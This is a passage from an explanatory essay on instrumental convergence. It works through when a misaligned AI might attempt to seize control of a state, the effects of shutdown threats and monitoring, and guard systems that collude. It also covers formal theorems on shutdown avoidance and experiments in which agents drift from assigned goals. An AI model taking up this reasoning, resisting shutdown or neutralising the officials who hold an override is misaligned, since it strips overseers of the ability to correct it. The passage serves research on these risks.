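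Bostrom points out that even the agent with the smaller goal might keep gathering resources, which it could use to check repeatedly that it really had made 32 paperclips. Each check would add very little, but that would be reason enough if the agent gave up nothing to get the resources and had no better use for its time. But a coup could fail, and if a failed attempt would lead people to destroy the paperclips, even a small risk of failure would outweigh the benefit of another count.

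Caution also raises the chance of success an agent needs before it should try to take control. Suppose cooperation gives an agent 36% of the computing time that it would get by controlling a state. If it values every hour equally, it should try to take control whenever its chance of success is above 36%. A more cautious agent might value each extra hour less than the last, so that total value grows with the square root of the time. Cooperation is then worth 60% as much as control, and the required chance rises to 60%. Most people value money this way, which is one reason they would not stake their home on a bet that slightly favoured them.

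People can make cooperation more attractive by giving an AI lawful ways to pursue harmless goals. But the value of cooperation also depends on what the agent expects people to do to it. Suppose the agent that gets 0.98 by cooperating learns that there is a 50% chance that people will retrain it to want something else. If it counts retraining as a total loss, the value of cooperation falls to 0.49, and so does the threshold. The threat motive lowers the value of cooperation, whereas the resource motive depends on how much better success would be.

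Human oversight both weakens and strengthens an AI's incentive to seize control. Monitoring and security make an attempt less likely to succeed, but the prospect of shutdown reduces what the AI can expect from cooperating. An AI that is certain to lose everything anyway loses nothing more by trying, unless it is averse to the act or people can make failure worse than shutdown. A government that plans to replace a misaligned system would therefore want strong security in place before the system finds out about the plan.

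Aversion to the act can remove the motive. In the fifth row of the table, the agent would gain only 0.02 from certain success, so an aversion of 0.03 rules out an attempt, however likely it was to succeed. A system with a somewhat faulty goal could still leave governments alone if it disliked deceiving and coercing people. If its goal were open-ended, so that success was worth far more than cooperation, the aversion would have to be much larger.

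An agent whose chances are below the threshold may behave like one with no interest in power. Bostrom warns that a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that yielded the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Such an agent might wait for its chances to improve, though it would risk being retrained in the meantime. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how it would behave if its chances were better.

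### Easy and non-easy takeover

Carlsmith distinguishes *easy* power-seeking, which is highly likely to succeed if an AI tries it, from *non-easy* power-seeking, which has a real but lower chance of success. Similarly, a person who "could" rob the local drug store and get away with it might be almost certain to succeed or might only have some chance, and this difference matters a great deal in deciding whether to try.

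If takeover is easy, most of the restraints in the table lose their force. Fear of failure hardly matters when failure is very unlikely, and an agent that gets 0.98 from cooperation would still attempt a takeover with a 99% chance of success. Inhibitions also protect people less, because an AI with many routes to power may find one that its inhibitions don't cover. For example, if it objects only to lying, it could use misleading but literally true statements. A slight preference for having power would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

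According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk mostly assumed this situation, with a single superintelligent system holding a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. MIRI expects superintelligence to surpass people in every capacity, including economic and military ones, which would make it almost certain to succeed. Carlsmith finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI progress becomes extremely fast, but he does not take it for granted, because by the time the first superintelligent system exists, many somewhat weaker systems will have been improving security and watching for signs of trouble.

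That defence could fail if the weaker systems cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch, or if each stops following human instructions for its own reasons. Carlsmith notes that faults in alignment are highly correlated between copies of one model and plausibly, to a lesser degree, between generations of models. This is a particular concern with self-developed AI. If one model trained both the system under suspicion and the systems guarding it, all of them may share the same fault, and the chance of a successful takeover could be higher than one would expect from the number of guards.

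When a takeover would not be easy, people can discourage an AI from attempting it by limiting what it can do, which Carlsmith calls *option control*, or by shaping what it wants, which he calls *motivation control*. Societies already use both to prevent crime, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. Neither has to be perfect, because an agent with fairly good motives has little reason to try if its odds of success are fairly poor.

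The calculation assumes that an agent weighs each outcome by its probability, which real systems may not do. Omohundro argues that a capable system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, until it behaved like an agent that maximises expected value. Such inconsistencies can waste resources, as when someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis keeps burning fuel driving in circles. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what would tempt an agent than for predicting what a particular model will do.

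### From useful means to catastrophic ends

Thorstad argues that defenders of the thesis slide between three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

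The table of what a state holds supports only the first claim. Thorstad illustrates the gap between the first claim and the second with a personal example. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to advance one. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad adds that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

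Unlike Thorstad, Omohundro's chess robot robs banks, because it wants money for chess books and tutors and nothing in its goals counts against theft. Much of the disagreement is about whether an advanced AI would be more like Thorstad or more like the robot. Today's language models have learned from human writing and from training that rewards many kinds of good conduct, so a single-minded chess player is a poor model of them. Thorstad's example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful, but his restraint comes from values that a badly misaligned system might lack, or might hold too weakly to resist a large gain.

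Defenders can also point out that Carlsmith's premise is more modest than Thorstad's third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which concerns a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith's premise requires only that some misaligned systems seek power in ways with large effects. If companies run thousands of systems with different goals, one without scruples could be enough to start an attempt to gain power, though the other systems and the people around them might stop it.

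Control of one state also falls between Thorstad's second and third claims. An agent does not need to rule the world to stop a ministry from shutting it down, so the argument about states does not have to assume that the agent wants world control. This weaker assumption supports only a weaker conclusion, because people elsewhere would still have their own governments and armies, and humanity as a whole would not yet have lost power. The agent might then treat those other states as new threats and try to expand, but that would be a further decision with its own probability.

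The bank analogy is also less reassuring for a state because a bank robber still has to fear the police afterwards, whereas an agent that controls the government also controls the police. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if there were no police, but some people would. Omohundro compares the chess robot to a sociopath, notes that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm, and recommends both cooperative goals and a similar system of law for AI. But law can deter an attempt to take over the state only beforehand, by making it likely to fail.

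Other critics doubt that the general thesis can support predictions at all. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the thesis has always been vaguely defined, perhaps too vaguely to have predicted anything meaningful, and that armchair predictions of this kind have a poor record. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the thesis with decision theory and finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards leaving less to chance and keeping their desires. Thorstad draws on Gallow's work to argue that these tendencies fall far short of a reason to disempower people, and that doing so could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

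Arepo's complaint is a reasonable objection to the bare claim that power is useful for almost any goal, because that claim is consistent with both an AI that seeks power and one that never does. Carlsmith's version is easier to test. It implies that a system with short tasks, modest goals and a strong dislike of deception should not try to control a government even when doing so would help it, and that attempts should become more likely as the odds of success improve or shutdown approaches. But researchers would have to infer a system's goals and aversions from its behaviour, and a system waiting for better odds could mislead them.

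### Seeking power without a purpose

The reasoning so far treats power as a means, which implies that a sensible agent will not try to seize a state when it has no chance of succeeding. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that some AI systems might try anyway. Reinforcement learning could lead a model to value power for its own sake, much as someone saving for a house can come to value money for its own sake. Taylor also points to persona selection, in which a model takes on one of the many characters it learned about from text. If that character is power-hungry, the model may seek power whether or not it would help the model do anything else.

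Such a taste would be especially dangerous in a system with uneven abilities. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with clear, checkable results, such as breaking into a computer. Judging whether a break-in would help a long plan to control a country is much harder to score, so a model may be far worse at it. Taylor worries that a model could successfully carry out the dangerous steps of a plan even if the whole plan had no plausible chance of working. For example, it might disable a defence ministry's network but have no way to command the country's soldiers.

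The thresholds in the worked example would not prevent this. They depend on the agent estimating its chances correctly. An agent that gets 0.6 from cooperation and wrongly believes it has a 70% chance of success will try to take control, even if its real chance is one in a thousand. An agent that enjoys exercising power for its own sake might try even if it knew the odds, because the attempt itself would give it some of what it wants.

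Taylor concludes that the danger from misguided power-seeking would arrive earlier than the danger from rational power-seeking, since a misguided system does not need to be strong enough to win. If people make the final step impossible, for example by requiring officers to confirm every order in person, a rational agent may give up, but a misguided one may still carry out the earlier steps and do damage along the way. Taylor therefore puts more weight on option control, which here means blocking the first break-in as well as the last step.

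Taylor argues through three scenarios, which illustrate how such an attempt could happen but not how likely it is. The argument also depends on training giving AI systems a desire for power, and so far there is little evidence that it has. But it doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent or the takeover to succeed, so it assumes less than the classic argument.

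## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Informal arguments for instrumental convergence use the terms "power" and "most goals" loosely. Since 2016, several researchers have defined both terms exactly and proved theorems about them. Their work partly answers Arepo's complaint that the thesis is too vague to predict anything. It also shows how much any prediction depends on assumptions about an agent's goals, which informal arguments can leave unstated.

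### Power as a number

Most of the theorems concern a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It resembles a one-player board game in which the squares are *states*. Each state describes everything that matters for the future. In each state the agent picks an *action*, which moves it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a *reward*, a number that the agent collects whenever it is there. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in every state, and an agent that follows an *optimal* policy collects as much reward as possible.

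An agent may value later rewards less than earlier ones. The *discount rate*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and about 3.5 after ten. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to test a common criticism, that people who fear power-seeking machines are simply treating them as human. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A reward function, which gives every state its reward, stands for a goal. The power of a state is then roughly the amount of reward an agent could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions:

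POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the state in question, and γ is the discount rate.
- *R* is a reward function, and *R*(*s*) is the reward it gives to state *s*.
- *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function *R* could collect from *s* onwards.
- E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution *D*, which says how likely each goal is. A different *D* can give a state a different POWER.
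- Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, since it can no longer change that.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into something like an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

The formula contains no term for other people or for control over them.

### A choice with four outcomes

Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down for good and entering a hallway with three doors, each leading to an outcome in which the agent then stays. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, such as one that makes every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

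Ties have probability zero, and no outcome is favored in advance, so each of the four has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The best outcome is therefore behind one of the three doors with probability 3/4. In those cases a patient agent avoids shutdown, because the brief stop in the hallway hardly matters to it. With *n* doors the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91% for ten doors and 99.9% for a thousand.

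The POWER of the two positions follows from the same set-up. An agent that has shut down gets one draw, which averages 1/2 if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in the hallway gets the highest of three draws, which averages 3/4. This matches the probability by coincidence, because the average depends on how rewards are spread, while the probability is 3/4 for any continuous distribution.

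The agent in this example has no dislike of shutdown, which is its favourite outcome in a quarter of cases.

### What "most reward functions" means

Drawing each state's reward independently from one distribution is a strong assumption. Turner and colleagues avoid it by counting rearrangements of rewards. The *orbit* of a reward function is the collection of reward functions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way.

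In the hallway example, suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the agent and the three doors are worth 6, 3 and 0, so the agent chooses to shut down. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and a door gets it in the other 18. Goals that favour the hallway therefore outnumber goals that favour shutdown by three to one, and the ratio is the same for any four different numbers.

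Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour an option when, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative. A tie would satisfy this definition, but they also prove that the reverse statement fails when one side has strictly more options. The definition counts every arrangement equally, however likely developers are to produce it. They acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

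The theorems extend this count to larger environments through a symmetry condition. One action leads to more options than another if relabelling some states would turn the second action's options into part of the first's. For a patient agent, the comparison only needs to cover the states or cycles where it could stay for ever. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it if the agent could settle in several other states or cycles. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of final situations.

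The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. In the mathematics, shutdown is a state like any other, except that the robot can't leave it.

It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. A state that offers more options can still be a detour for most of the goals an agent might have.

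### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Real systems rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown has *n* rearrangements that avoid shutdown, none of them shared with another such setting. Then within each orbit (all the rearrangements of a given setting), the settings that avoid shutdown outnumber those that lead to it by at least *n* to one.

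The paper's Pac-Man example has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the agent chooses death. Swapping death's value with either fruit's makes the agent choose that fruit, so each goal that favours death has two rearranged versions that favour a fruit. The theorem also covers an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random, and one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. It does not cover an agent that chooses death whatever its settings.

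This generality weakens the link to goals. An agent that picks outcomes at random has no goals, but by this definition it still tends to seek power. That tendency comes entirely from the environment, in which more outcomes require the agent to survive than don't.

The result also depends on whether one shuffles rewards among actions or among final outcomes. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If one shuffles rewards among actions, most settings favour one of the four fatal actions, and the player dies. If one shuffles rewards among final outcomes, most settings favour survival, and the player climbs down. Turner and Tadepalli consider shuffling among outcomes more relevant, because people want systems that they can direct towards outcomes.

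They also speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. An older learning algorithm never left the game's first room under any reward scheme they considered, so changing the rewards could not send it elsewhere. Changing the rewards probably could redirect a newer algorithm that explores more thoroughly. On this view, a weak agent's failure to seek power shows only that it cannot find a way to do so, and is little evidence of what it would like to do.

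### Agents whose goals come from training

Training does not pick goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), then at DeepMind, tried to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was at the end of the level throughout training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set. When experimenters later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

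Krakovna and Kramar suppose that training picks one goal from this set at random. The agent then enters a situation unlike any in training and can either shut down or carry on. Rewards for states it has never visited did not affect its behaviour in training, so shuffling those rewards produces a goal that is still in the set.

Suppose a goal favours shutdown, and we swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly, so the new goal favours carrying on if the agent is patient enough. With *n* such states, the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), as in the hallway.

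The farther away those states are, the more patient the agent must be. A state counts towards *n* only if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. If the agent can stay in a state after reaching it, a state ten steps away counts when γ is above about 0.82, and one 1,000 steps away counts when γ is above about 0.995. Control of a government would presumably take many steps to reach, so the result agrees with Carlsmith's condition that an agent must care about outcomes over a long period.

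The most important assumption, picking at random from the set, is hard to accept. It implies that training teaches an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations, so an agent that had accepted shutdown a thousand times would be no more likely to accept it in a new building. Trained systems do carry habits, both good and bad, into new situations. Even the CoinRun agent kept its habit of running to the end of the level.

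The theorem also requires that no reward be negative. Developers often subtract a point for each step to make an agent finish sooner, and an agent trained this way might prefer shutdown because it ends the losses. Krakovna and Kramar list both assumptions among those they would like to see relaxed.

### Taking resources from places an agent does not care about

Unlike these results, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier MIRI paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), is directly about resources. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent's utility, a number for how good it finds the final result, is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent can use resources taken from one region to act in another.

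A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that uses resources but eventually gives back those resources and more, as a solar panel can produce more energy than went into making it. Suppose a cheap lunch in one region would let the agent achieve more utility elsewhere than it could without outside resources. If the agent's utility does not depend on what happens in that region, then every one of its optimal plans takes resources from it. The conclusion still holds if its utility depends slightly on the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most utility it could lose there.

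The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it, to get one unit of energy, and spend that unit to flip another bit. Suppose its home region contains three 0s, and it gains one point of utility for each 0 it flips to a 1. Another region, where people live, contains three bits that it doesn't care about. If it leaves that region alone, it has to burn one of its own 0s to flip another, and ends up with a single 1. If it burns the three bits in the people's region, it ends up with three 1s. If it also gained one point for leaving that region untouched, it would still prefer to take the bits, by three points to two. If leaving the region untouched were worth three points, it would prefer to leave it alone, by four to three.

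In this model, there are limits on when the agent would trade with people or ignore them, the two outcomes critics had suggested for powerful machines. It trades only while trade brings in more than force would, and it ignores a region only if the resources there are not worth collecting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth's resources probably would be worth collecting, given its sunlight and living matter.

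The agent in the model knows everything it needs to and always finds the best plan. It also stands outside the world it acts on, so nobody can damage it unless the modeller adds special rules. Other agents are only features of a region, and the agent can predict how that region will react. These simplifications leave out most of what makes it dangerous to seize something from a government.

### Whether the count predicts behaviour

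Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, and says many of his points should apply to its successors. One objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. Turner and colleagues connect the two only through a conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Having POWER means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to save the whales, for example.

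This objection is strong against the claim that AI systems would seek permanent control over humanity. It is weaker against the argument about states, because an agent that avoids shutdown has a reason to influence the officials who could order it. But the theorem does not show that the agent would choose influencing officials over hiding, bargaining or making itself useful.

Another objection is that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had 97 states and the hallway still had three doors, the best of the 100 outcomes would lie in Dreamland 97% of the time. The counting argument would then imply that most agents choose to enter Dreamland.

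A defender can accept this prediction, but then people could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If 97 dull states count as one, little follows from shutdown counting as one. This is the most damaging of the three objections, because *n*/(*n* + 1) means little without a principled way to decide what *n* is.

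The remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but someone with an ordinary upbringing could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that this person will commit a crime.

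The count could still serve as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues defend it roughly this way, but concede that designers' efforts provide further information. That information is less useful if an AI system designs its successor's training and people cannot check its choices. Even then, the successor's goals would come from its training, and nothing suggests they would resemble a random shuffle.

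### Random desires and incomplete rankings

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, finds that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that allow more choices later. This is in addition to the two biases mentioned earlier, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping present desires. A bias makes a choice somewhat more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Gallow does not find a bias towards survival. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that nobody should give "better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival. Two of the biases conflict when it comes to seeking power. An early move that keeps many options open starts many possible plans, so a random agent is somewhat more likely to favour one of them. But such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to favour them. In an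 online comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow reported having "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Another philosophical paper, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and finds the existing accounts inadequate. The theorems settle this by defining an action as promoting a goal if it leads to the most reward or utility.

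Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, is more sympathetic to the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he drops the discounted rewards of Markov decision processes and considers an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could bring about. The more of these lotteries it has, the more power it has. The agent's utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

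If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival fits this pattern if a living agent could always produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, an assumption Tarsney calls an idealisation.

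Real choices seldom have this form, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. The proof compares the ability to prevent something with the ability to promote something. With four possible outcomes, it works as follows:

| Type of agent | Can rule out one outcome, leaving 1/3 for each of the others | Can raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others |
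|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The numbers are the highest expected utility each agent can get. The agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one outcome it dislikes, while the agent that is hard to please prefers to make its one good outcome more likely. Which ability gives more power therefore depends on the agent. Similarly, a court that can strike down laws and a ministry that can fund projects would suit different agents, so nobody could predict which one an AI system would want without knowing something about its goals.

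Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would prefer another position, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The thesis predicts a good deal about future systems if they have a good chance of getting such power. But it may predict very little if they have many rivals, as powerful people do now, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

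### Human override as a cost that all goals share

Clark, a mathematician at Eastern University, tries to avoid counting goals. Clark starts from the fact that people can override an AI system by changing its goal or stopping it. If an agent regards its goal as settled, any chance of a harmful override reduces how much of that goal it can expect to achieve, whatever the goal is.

Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interferes and 40 if somebody does. A 10% chance of an override lowers its expected total to 94 units. Halving that chance would raise the total by 3 units, whether the agent makes paperclips or cures diseases. The risk of an override lowers the expected total in this example however goals are distributed, so Dreamland and the objection about shuffled goals do not affect this result.

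An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to make the override ineffective, for instance by managing the people who hold it. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare equally, even great harm to a thousand officials hardly changes the total for eight billion people. Clark calculates that, under simplifying assumptions, this harm deters the agent only if the share of people who hold the override is at least as large as the share of the goal that the agent would recover. In the example above, about 6% of humanity, or 480 million people, would have to hold it.

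This argument comes closest, of the formal arguments here, to giving a motive for capturing a government, since in most countries a few officials could order an AI system's shutdown. But it assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that thinks its goal or methods may be wrong has a reason to keep people in charge, and Clark accepts that the incentive can then reverse. The argument also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that harm to the officials does not spread to anyone else, although capturing a government would normally affect everyone it governs. It shows only that an override is a disadvantage to the agent. Whether an agent would act on this depends on how demanding and risky the alternatives are, so Clark presents the result as an incentive, not a prediction.

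### What a theorem about a state would need

None of these theorems is about governments or armies. To apply one to either, a researcher would need a defensible way to count the outcomes that control of it would make possible. The theorem would also need to use a distribution of goals like those that training produces.

A theorem about control over governments and militaries would also have to include other people. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER disempower others. Tarsney leaves the same question open, and notes that people need not compete for power. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would agree to whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. But two groups with opposing plans cannot both command the same army.

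Finally, the theorem would need to account for the chance of failure. The agent in the hallway can walk through any door, but an attempt to seize a state could end in the agent's destruction. To add this risk to the worked case, suppose an agent can reach *k* outcomes lawfully. Control of a state would add *m* more, but an attempt succeeds only with probability *p*, and failure is worth 0. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of random goals for which an attempt is the better choice is *pᵏ* × *m*/(*m* + *k*). The table applies this formula to a state that adds 600 outcomes. Its last column instead uses a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest (a Fréchet distribution with shape parameter 1).

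| Chance of success | 3 lawful outcomes, even rewards | 10 lawful outcomes, even rewards | 3 lawful outcomes, heavy-tailed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 34% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 95% |

When there is no risk (top row), almost every goal favours the side with more outcomes, as in the theorems. With even rewards, the share of goals that do so falls quickly as risk is added, because the best of a few lawful outcomes is usually too good for the agent to gamble. More lawful options lower the share further. With heavy-tailed rewards, the best outcome is often worth so much more than the best lawful one that even a 10% chance of success would justify an attempt.

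The first and last columns have the same number of outcomes, so the difference between 0.1% and 95% comes entirely from the assumed spread of rewards. Researchers cannot determine from mathematics alone which spread, if either, resembles the goals of a trained AI system, so they have to study how such systems behave.

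## Experiments on goal drift

To find out which goal a system is pursuing, experimenters put it in a situation where two goals require different actions, then record which goal its actions fit. This can show that the system's behaviour has moved away from its assigned goal, but often doesn't show why. The system may have adopted another goal, copied a pattern in the preceding text, or lost track of its instructions.

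### Wrong goals in simple games

The first demonstrations used small agents in video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned to pursue keys as well as chests in a maze. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward.

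The training mazes were unlikely to expose this fault, because an agent that cared only about chests would have behaved in much the same way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reuses the game, classifies most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests as suitable for distinguishing the two goals, and most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests as unsuitable.

In CoinRun, the coin originally lay at the end of every training level. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. This supports Thorstad's view that broad training reduces misgeneralisation, although the experimenters already knew which feature of the game to vary.

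Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that kept learning while it cut down trees for reward in a small grid world. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best plan was to cut few when they were scarce. At first the agent was so clumsy that cutting faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared every tree in most copies of its world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a variant where bare land never regrew, the agent cut down all the trees and had no way to recover.

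The agent's growing skill created the situation that exposed its wrong goal. An AI that improves itself would keep creating such situations, and it could learn only from reversible mistakes.

Shah and colleagues also found the fault in a language model whose weights stayed fixed. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten examples in which its replies requested the values of two unknowns before giving their sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask a question before answering.

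### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Language models now take most of their goals from written instructions, and later experiments tested whether they keep to those instructions over a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. A model's goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before anything else), was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. Each step represented one financial quarter, in which the model received news and prices and could buy or sell. Clients and staff sent emails pressing for the other goal but never ordered the model to switch.

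All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. The researchers scored drift as the fall, under pressure, in the share of the budget that a model invested in the right stocks. A model that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. After 30 quarters, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer prompt, which told the model that this was its one and only goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

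The most effective emails appealed to the helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty that developers train into models, for example by describing pension funds that needed better returns. Some of this drift was therefore a conflict between two things people had asked for rather than a new goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on models released in 2025, with the firmer kind of prompt and a simpler score:

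*D* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*G* − *A*) / *T*

Here *G* is the money the agent currently holds in stocks that serve its assigned goal, *A* is the money in stocks that work against it, and *T* is the total budget. If an agent with a budget of 100 puts 70 into stocks that serve its goal and 30 into stocks that work against it, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30)/100 = 0.3. An agent with its whole budget in stocks that serve its goal scores 0, and one with its whole budget in stocks that work against it scores 1. Idle money counts half as much as money invested the wrong way, so an agent with 70 in the right stocks and 30 in cash would score 0.15.

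The newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) all showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, still drifted.

The result changed when a newer model took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had it continue the run for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, mostly further than before. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason in writing before they act usually identified the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

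This weakness matters for AI that helps build AI because agents often continue work that other agents began. A model that passes every test from a clean start may still pick up a fault from files another agent left.

How easily a model picks up another model's drift depends on the task. In a second simulation, models ordered the queue in an emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure from patient deaths and messages from the administration to go by medical need. Drift was the share of possible ordering mistakes that a model made. With two insured and two uninsured patients waiting, there are four possible mistakes, so placing one uninsured patient ahead of one insured patient would score 0.25. Most newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues suspect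 that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

The score measures only departure from instructions, whether or not the new behaviour is worse. In the emergency room, for example, an agent that drifted would treat the sickest patients first, which many people would prefer.

### When a temporary goal outlasts its purpose

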